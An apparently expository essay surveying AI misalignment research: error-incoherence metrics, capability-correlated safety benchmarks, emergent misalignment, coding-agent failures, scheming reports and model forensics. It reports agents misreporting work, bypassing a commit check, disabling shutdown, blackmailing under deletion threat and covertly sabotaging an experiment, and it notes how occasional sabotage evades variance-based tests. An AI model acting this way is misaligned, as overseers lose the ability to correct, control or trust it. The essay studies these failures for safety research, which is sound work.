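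In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that an AI could be misaligned because it narrowly pursues the wrong goal, or because it doesn't pursue any consistent goal. People often behave in the second way, which the essay calls being a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They divide a system's average error into two parts:

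error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true value is 10 and one system always answers 12. Its average answer is 2 too high, so its squared bias is 4, and its variance is 0 because its answers never differ. Another system answers 8 or 12 equally often. Its average answer is exactly right, so it has no bias, but every answer is 2 away from the average, which makes the variance 4. Both systems have a squared error of 4. The paper's main measure, which it calls error-incoherence, is

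error-incoherence = variance / error.

This is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. A system that answered 10 or 14 equally often would score 0.5, because its squared bias and its variance would both be 4.

Multiple-choice answers have no numerical distance from the truth, so Hägele and colleagues used a version of the measure based on log loss. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 every time has a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, all of it bias. A model that alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 has losses of 0.22 and 1.61, which also average 0.92. Averaging its log-probabilities for each option, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the right option a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. This loss is the bias, and the remaining 0.22 is variance, so the model's error-incoherence is about 0.24.

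On this view, consistent errors correspond to misalignment, while scattered errors resemble industrial accidents. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues give an example of such an accident, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers from each model to each question.

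For every task and model, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general knowledge questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to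 move towards it steadily.

Averaging several independent answers divides their variance by the number of answers but doesn't change their bias. If the system that answers 8 or 12 gave four such answers, the variance of their average would be 1 instead of 4. Averaging wouldn't help the system that always answers 12. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, but noted that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

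### Consistent errors without an aim

The ratio gives the wrong result for simple machines when used as a test for misalignment. A calculator whose 5 key enters a 6 returns 1,120 every time someone asks for 15 × 70. Its error is pure bias, but it has no aims. The Pentium division bug also caused pure bias on any given pair of numbers. The uninformed model's error is pure bias too if it answers 20 mg per kg on every run.

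The opposite problem arises when an agent pursues a bad aim only some of the time. Suppose an agent fails a pass-or-fail test on a fraction q of its attempts, with a pass scoring 1 and a failure 0. Its average score is 1 − q, so the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Together these make q, and

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q.

An agent that deliberately sabotages one job in 100, chosen at random, therefore scores 0.99 and its sabotage looks accidental, while an honest agent that always fails because it lacks the skill scores 0 and looks misaligned.

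The result also depends on what testers treat as the same question. If one user insists on 20 mg per kg, the deferential model repeats 20 on every run, and its error is all bias. If half the users insist on 20 and half on 10, its answers average 15, which is the correct rate. Testers who pooled these users would find no bias, although the model was deferring every time.

### Objections to the measure and the authors' replies

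In the forum post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias in what a system is inclined to do. The small networks in the curve experiment had a large bias, but only because they couldn't follow the path. RobertM also imagined a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error would come from variance, but this wouldn't show that the model was safe. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

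Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought the imagined one would be in a much better position than one dominated by bias, because any unintended goal would probably vary between runs unless training had directly rewarded it. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive schemer fits the framework, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. RobertM said in the same discussion that such a system could look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it, which is true of the agent that sabotages one job in 100.

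One of the paper's authors conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligence. A more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency". The authors revised the blog post, and the paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, now uses "error-incoherence" where its conference listing has "incoherence".

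A defender of the paper argued that scattered failures are at least some evidence against a competent system with a wrong goal. Such a system would usually find the best way to reach its goal and take it every time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Another commenter answered that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in games where a predictable player loses.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the options on a multiple-choice question than a short one can. If so, the questions themselves would make answers vary more after longer reasoning, whichever model answered them.

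The choice of tasks also limits the paper's conclusions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen training objective would add to bias, and that this source of bias could dominate as models become more capable, but they believe their tasks involved little of it. A model answering a science question has no obvious reason to aim at anything but the right answer, so its consistent errors are more likely to be misconceptions than signs of a bad goal. The results are evidence of how models of that generation failed at difficult work, but the tasks gave misalignment few chances to appear.

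### Whether more capable models still have the fault

A consistent error that averaging can't remove may still disappear in a better model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argued that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist as models improve. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. They proposed this as a way to choose research topics, but it also suggests defining an alignment problem as one that remains when models merely become more capable.

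They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighting of the tests that separated the models most. Each model's weighted total was its capability score, which captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results. For example, a very small Qwen model scored −7.56 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

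They next compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability come 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

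| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY, questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS, recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval, treating groups equally | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
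| MACHIAVELLI, avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. Scores improved with capability on benchmarks that tested whether a model knew moral norms, but not on those that tested how it tended to behave. The criterion therefore seems to classify the two drug models correctly. A more capable successor to the uninformed model would probably know the rate, but a more capable successor to the deferential model might defer just as much. The criterion would also count the Codex result as an alignment problem, since the gap there grew with model size.

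### What later studies found

Later studies mostly agree that safe behaviour doesn't come automatically with capability, though none found a stable relationship. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and found no clear link. In the original set, models that scored higher on the knowledge tests were better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but chose blackmail or leaks more often. Among the first six models that the researchers added, however, the higher-scoring ones behaved more safely (0.54).

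In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to design a test whose results did not depend on capability. They gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool that could complete the same job, and explicitly warned them against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages pressured the agent, for example with a shortage of time or money. Choosing the safe tool takes little skill, and the researchers found that general capability was largely unrelated to how often models chose the harmful one. But o4-mini's rate of harmful choices rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its description and the warnings were unchanged. Some of those choices may reflect a failure to read or weigh the warning, so capability may still have affected the results.

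Newer models show a similar separation between capability and avoiding harm. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) covers scenarios about human rights in everyday life. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score, 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6, but was barely better than Kimi K2.6 at avoiding harm.

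### Cured faults and persistent ones

Correlations with capability can change over time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of *Safetywashing* by its authors, notes that truthfulness seemed less correlated with scale in weaker models, and suggests that sycophancy may follow the same path. In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, so by this criterion repeating misconceptions was an alignment problem. By 2024, the same behaviour counted as a capability problem.

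A fault that disappears as models become more capable may still have been misalignment. Suppose the deferential model's successor is better at judging what pleases people, works out that doctors are happier in the long run with correct doses, and so answers 15 mg per kg. The older model was still withholding a figure it had. The new one may still be aiming for approval, which could lead to errors again when a doctor has no way to check its answer.

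The correlations also can't show that greater capability removed the errors. A company's more capable models often receive newer safety training as well. If capability and safety training improve together, benchmark scores will correlate with capability even if the safety training caused all of the improvement.

Other faults persist as models become more capable, even though they involve no aim. A larger model that learned only from the old edition of the drug guidance would still answer 20. *Safetywashing* also includes image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. More accurate classifiers were no better at resisting tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image (the correlation was −0.42), but this doesn't show that they aimed to mislabel it. Knowledge useful for weapons grows with capability because it is itself a capability, and a model can have that knowledge and always refuse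 to share it.

A problem that persists as models become more capable is worth working on now, because waiting for better models won't solve it, but its persistence is weak evidence about whether it is an alignment problem.

### Misalignment after narrow training

Training can also reduce a model's capability, and some of the resulting failures may look like misalignment. This matters most in research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

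In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before training. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humanity.

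*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The bias and variance criterion works poorly here. If a model gave a misaligned answer 20% of the time on every question, its error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail scale would be 0.8, and its advice to harm people would look accidental.

A referee's report in the article's *Peer Review File* notes that the effect doesn't appear if the users in the training examples deliberately ask for insecure code. This counts against the explanation that the training damaged the model's general abilities, because learning to write bad code would presumably damage them in either case. The broad misbehaviour seems to depend on what the examples imply about why the code is bad. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the fine-tuning wears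 away the alignment the model acquired earlier.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that few studies have checked such alternatives thoroughly. They fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet-related themes. They also found that the misalignment rate for an identical set of answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and cut-off.

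### A benchmark that checks for lost ability

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count misalignment as emergent only if it appears outside the subject of the training and reflects a real change in behaviour "rather than a loss of capability". Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

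For each behaviour, they compare its rate before training, r, with its rate afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so the model has moved halfway from its original rate to 100%. The researchers separately test science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. If the average of these scores falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises, they flag the result as possibly due to lost ability.

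| Model | Average rise in misaligned behaviour (Δ) | Change in capability, points | Change in share of coherent answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
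| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral-3-14B showed both the largest rise in misalignment and the largest loss of capability, so lost ability may explain part of its score. The two Gemma 3 models suggest that it can't explain the whole effect. Their misalignment rose by almost the same amount, but the smaller model lost 5.9 points of capability while the larger one gained 1.3. Gemma-4-31B also lost no capability on average, yet its Δ for deception was 0.425. (Deception was already common before training, at between 46% and 70% across the models, which leaves less room for it to rise and makes Δ larger for a given increase.)

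The capability tests may still miss some damage. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on them, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. EMERGE leaves incoherent answers out of the misalignment scores, so the remaining answers may not be typical of the model. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

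Hallucination is one of the eight behaviours, and as Domingues and colleagues acknowledge, a false answer could mean that the model has lost a fact, even if its arithmetic is as good as before. Dangerous advice is easier to investigate because testers can ask about the danger separately. In the original experiments, for example, some answers told users to electrocute themselves. If the same model correctly answers that touching a live wire can kill, missing knowledge is very unlikely to explain that advice.

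## Finding the cause of suspicious behaviour in tests and in use

Testers can check whether a model knows that a live wire is dangerous by asking it separately, but nobody does this in ordinary use. Researchers who want to know how often models misbehave in use have to work from logs and screenshots, and their totals depend heavily on what they count as misbehaviour.

### Corrections in coding sessions

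In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. They count an episode as misalignment if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. They used GPT-5.4 to search each session for possible episodes, which produced a list of 29,896. A second check removed almost half of them, because some involved behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer and others relied on facts that weren't in the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted about 93% as genuine.

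In 38% of the episodes the agent broke an explicit instruction, such as a request to keep a change small. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 18% it wrote faulty code. In 23% it misreported its own work, for example by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't. (One episode can fall into several of these groups.)

Under this rule, the uninformed model and the deferential model both produce an episode of misalignment if a doctor corrects their answer of 1,400 mg, but neither produces one if the doctor misses the error. The rule is a sensible way to find out how much trouble agents cause their users, but it doesn't separate agents that are unable to do a job from those that are able to do it but don't.

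The causes were harder to establish. GPT-5.4 attributed 36% of episodes to a failure to follow instructions, a leftover category for cases where the agent had clearly received an instruction and nothing more specific explained the failure. It couldn't determine a cause for 27% of all episodes, or for 48% of those in which the agent misreported its work. The cause matters most for misreporting, because an agent that says its tests passed when they failed may be lying or may wrongly believe that they passed.

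More than 90% of the episodes did no more than waste the developer's effort or reduce their trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to undo. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent relative to the number of messages that developers sent. A growing share of them involved disobeyed instructions or false reports, while a shrinking share involved faulty code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. But because episodes became less frequent overall, the growing share doesn't show that false reports became more common.

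### Public reports of scheming

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched much more narrowly, for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They looked in conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X (formerly Twitter). Their search terms found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. They used a cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, to reduce these to 183,420.

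Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post out of 9, following the opposite rule. If it was unsure whether a post showed scheming or an ordinary error, it had to assume an ordinary error. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The researchers call these 698 cases "scheming-related" rather than scheming, and they include misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment. Most scored exactly 5, which means that an ordinary error was the less plausible explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report was not fully credible.

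No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

The table shows how much the totals depend on the rule.

| Rule for counting | Total |
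|---|---|
| Coding sessions: everything GPT-5.4 first flagged | 29,896 |
| Coding sessions: the log shows that the developer objected | 16,118 |
| Coding sessions: the agent also misreported its work | about 3,640 |
| Coding sessions: the damage was also hard to undo | 11 |
| Posts on X: possible signs of scheming | 183,420 |
| Posts on X: separate incidents scoring at least 5 | 698 |
| Posts on X: separate incidents scoring at least 6 | 182 |
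| Posts on X: separate incidents scoring at least 7 | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes 74% of the incidents. Because the method assumes error in doubtful cases, it will also tend to miss an agent with a plausible excuse, which a capable schemer would presumably try to have.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This makes it less likely that incidents rose simply because people were talking more about scheming. But neither figure measures how many agents people were using, so the risk from each agent may have grown much less than the number of incidents.

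### Asking why a model acted

Choosing how to respond to a particular incident requires knowing its cause, which a count of incidents doesn't show. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was trying to make the program run faster, a filter that asks for a person's approval before destructive commands should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and its developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

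The researchers call investigating such cases model forensics. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by asking whether the model knew it was going against the developer's intent. The researchers use the same distinction, but ask about the user's intent instead.

*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then change part of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. There is no independent record of the model's reasons to confirm the answer, so the researchers look for separate experiments that lead to the same conclusion. They practised on six situations in which agents did something worrying.

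### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

One of these cases involved Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user asked it to improve a code library in three small steps. It had to add a type checker, a program that looks for places where code handles the wrong kind of data, and set it to run automatically before anyone could commit a change (save it to the project's history). It also had to add a marker file and commit it.

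The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's own commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors first or get the commit through by violating the user's instructions. It chose a workaround in 13% of attempts. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors "would be a lot of work" and claims that its approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should use fewer workarounds when there was less work to avoid. They reduced the number of type errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. If it had misunderstood the task and concluded that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same situation as if someone else were doing the job, but it never did.

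They then tested whether Kimi knew that it was acting against the user's wishes. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done. The researchers let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one that would catch it. If Kimi was covering up, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing all the errors, but it didn't.

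They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also said they could easily be wrong, because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. The number of attempts matters too. If Kimi tried the task 200 times, for example, a 13% rate would produce only 26 workarounds. Even if it hid none of them, its true rate of covering up could still be as high as about 12%, by the rule of three.

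The third-person question is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a different experiment, investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking whether it had been legitimate to read a file containing a secret number. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* notes that Kimi said yes 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when asked about someone else's. A model may treat a shortcut as acceptable while taking it, yet reject it when asked about another's conduct. Kimi could have sincerely thought during the original task that it shouldn't fix the errors.

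Whether the workaround counts as an alignment failure also depends on the definition. It counts under Leike's definition if Kimi could have fixed the errors, regardless of what Kimi thought the user would say. It probably also counts under Carlsmith's if avoiding effort has become one of Kimi's objectives. The case is undecided only under a definition that requires the model to know it is going against someone's wishes.

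### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Some worrying behaviour, such as apparent self-preservation, has a less worrying cause. In one experiment, models working through mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the cause was ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The behaviour disappeared when the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority.

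A model with a strong drive to keep running should have continued the behaviour after that change, so the result is evidence against such a drive. A weak preference for staying on, or for finishing a task, could still have decided what the model did when the instructions were ambiguous. The original behaviour also matters in practice, because people often give agents conflicting instructions without saying which take priority.

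*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that removes some of this ambiguity. Researchers insert a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent doing an ordinary task. The agent can then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. If the agent confirms the signature and still refuses, doubt about who sent the request is no longer a good explanation.

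*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, examines a stronger claim, which it calls "Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty", and concludes that experiments so far provide far too little evidence for it. According to a related theoretical argument, almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off. The review finds that this argument needs substantial extra assumptions about what the system's goals are and how much weight each one has.

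### Other harmless explanations, and how harmless they are

In another case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers had inserted fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. Anthropic investigated and found that the model took the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. It had been trained to ignore such attacks. The user still received false search results, but the explanation gives developers something specific to fix.

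Kimi K2 Thinking is a less certain example. Researchers asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general. They also gave it practice problems, and it often wrote their answers into the prompt. Kimi stopped doing this when the software made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The researchers concluded that it had shown poor judgement and hadn't been cheating deliberately. But a person cheating deliberately might also stop if they had to report on it every few minutes.

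Blackmail experiments with Claude Opus 4.1 leave even more unexplained. The model had threatened people when it faced deletion, and its prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly caused much of the behaviour, but 18% is still a high rate.

The post lists ten such cases, chosen to show that a bad action alone doesn't prove bad intent, so we can't use the list to estimate what proportion of worrying behaviour is harmless. Cases built for practice aren't representative either. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends choosing behaviour that well-known effects of training don't easily explain, since otherwise there is little to investigate.

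"Benign" also has a fairly broad meaning in the list. It covers the finding that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks. That explanation rules out a plot against the user, but by Carlsmith's definition, giving too much weight to finishing a task is a problem with the model's objectives and therefore a form of misalignment.

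### Sabotage that a model tried to hide

Some cases are much harder to explain as mistakes. In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would remove parts of a model's internal activity connected with introspection, and the project leader had overruled it.

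In one run, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the staff would notice and restart it, so it decided "to intervene subtly". It secretly changed the files so that the experiment would have no effect. It considered mentioning this in its report, but left it out and reported success. It disclosed the change only after the leader asked directly about the files.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one of 20 runs. Many of the others also intervened but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

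Gemini's plan in the run described above depended on knowing that the staff would object, so ignorance of their wishes can't explain what it did. Its behaviour is misaligned by the definitions of Leike, Carlsmith, and Shah and colleagues. It is also misaligned by Christiano's definition, unless Gemini was trying to do what its operators would want on reflection, which is hard to reconcile with hiding its actions from them.

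Role-play is a more serious alternative explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had separately found that Gemini often treats such situations as puzzles that call for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences. In this experiment, Gemini said it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar, but the groups are small, and Gemini may have suspected a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini, so the results are a poor guide to how models compare in general.

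Comparing runs can also help when a model assists someone else's wrongdoing. In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading account of the money they were owed. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. GPT-5.5 could therefore recognise the problem, though this doesn't prove that it did so in the run where it helped.

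### Reward hacking in stronger and weaker models

An agent that cheats and gets rewarded may have worked out that cheating would earn the reward, or it may be repeating a habit that training reinforced. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models, the most capable ones, but not in weaker models.

Habitual and strategic cheating are easy to confuse in a single transcript. Suppose a coding agent changes a test so that its faulty program passes. An agent acting from habit might also do this when nobody will score the result, or when fixing the program would be easier. A strategic agent should cheat more when the reward is larger or honest work is harder, and should stop when cheating no longer benefits it. Investigators can vary these conditions separately, as they varied the number of type errors in Kimi's case.

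Greater capability may therefore change a fault without removing it. If a weak model and a strong one both cheat on 10% of tasks, they would score the same on a benchmark that measures cheating. But the weak model would probably keep using the same trick until someone trained it out, while the strong one might switch to cheating where nobody checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they receive.

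A model can cheat strategically and still respond to considerations other than reward. The forensics researchers found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated blatantly at puzzles and that changing the prompt rarely stopped it. When they made it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. One possible explanation is that the model treated cheating as acceptable when it wouldn't be unfair to an opponent. The researchers say they would have been more worried if the human opponent had made no difference.

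### When the evidence runs out

Investigators rely on the chain of thought for their first hypotheses, but it may not give the real reasons for an action. Aditya and Gerson, who carried out several of these investigations, tested this with Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment in a company. Kimi found in the company's documents that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and it added a warning to investors in 65% of runs.

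Kimi's reasoning mentioned legal duties, ethics and protection of investors, often all at once. Aditya and Gerson removed these one at a time. Removing the ethical material reduced the rate to 35%. That reduction was about three times as large as the one from any other single change, even though ethics was not the reason Kimi gave most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several considerations together.

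Disclosure also depended on the recipient. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. If human rights were the only consideration, Kimi would presumably have told the regulator at least as often as the board. The recipient's financial stake seems to have influenced Kimi as well, which would have been hard to discover from its reasoning alone.

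Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference in the original task, but it reduced the warnings once the researchers had removed several stronger influences. An investigator who tried only the first comparison would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter.

Investigators might be able to check what a model writes by looking inside the network, but the tools for this are still limited. Anthropic reports negative results from an evaluation of interpretability tools for explaining models' behaviour. It cautions that most of the behaviours in that evaluation were fairly simple, and that anyone able to run the model could have found the answers by changing the situation and watching the result. The tools may be more useful when investigators can't do that.

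After a real incident, investigators often can't repeat the situation that led to it. They need the full conversation record and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and the agent may have used websites that have since changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the randomness in models' decisions as a basic limit on reconstructing what an agent did. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 500, an investigator who repeats the same situation 100 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it happen again.

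A capable misaligned model would make the cause of its behaviour harder to find by misbehaving mainly where it had a plausible excuse. It might also recognise the investigators' tests. For these reasons, the forensics researchers think their methods can work on powerful AI systems but not on superintelligent ones. The methods also depend on investigators reading the model's reasoning. A classifier that could answer any yes-or-no question about the model wouldn't replace reading the reasoning, because investigators would still need to know which questions to ask.

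### Whether the tests project human motives

Some critics think these investigations start from the wrong assumptions. Gupta and colleagues cite a comparison with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which scientists relied too much on anecdotes and saw human abilities in the animals' behaviour. They warn that researchers who describe models as deceptive or self-preserving may be making a similar error.

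The same behaviour can have different causes. A model that blocks its own shutdown may be following unclear instructions, playing a part suggested by the prompt, applying a learned habit of finishing tasks, or pursuing a goal of its own. Gupta and colleagues argue that many experiments lack the comparisons needed to separate these explanations. They ask researchers to match each claim to its evidence, not to stop describing models in human terms altogether. Showing that a model blocks a shutdown requires less evidence than showing which process inside the model caused it.

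Their audit of DeceptionBench shows how weak some of the evidence can be. The benchmark's labels reportedly agreed with human judgments 97.1% of the time, but 18% of its scenarios lacked the information needed to determine the truth. Agreement between judges does little to show that a label is correct if they can't tell from the scenario whether a statement is false.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based *AM-BENCH* on the fraud triangle, a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. They used it to write 35 workplace scenarios, such as one in which an agent learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to respond improperly. The theory helped them vary the scenarios systematically, but a model might misbehave for reasons that have no counterpart in human fraud.

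Their results gave them some reason to change the theory, because human fraudsters normally know what they are doing, whereas some models acted harmfully without showing in their reasoning that they understood the situation. The researchers therefore ask four yes-or-no questions about the reasoning: whether the model noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and justified its choice. If all four answers are yes, they treat the harmful act as a failure of values. If only some are yes, the model may lack ability, or its written reasoning may be incomplete.

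*If we had a misalignment warning shot* accepts much of the criticism. It notes that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text but not at the next, or that one part of its network may drive an action while another registers disapproval. The paper uses "motivation" in the spirit of the intentional stance, to mean a simple factor that helps explain behaviour in many situations.

Defined that way, Kimi's "laziness" projects less human psychology onto the model than it seems to. The word can be replaced with "a tendency to choose the option that takes less work", and the prediction about type errors stays the same. "Self-preservation" was a worse predictor in the shutdown experiment, because the behaviour disappeared after a change that should not have stopped a model with a drive to survive. A human term is useful if it predicts what the model will do in a new situation.

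Harmless explanations can also project a human state of mind onto a model, such as when someone says it was "confused" or showed "poor judgement", though critics point this out less often. Investigators should apply the same tests to these explanations, especially since developers may prefer them.

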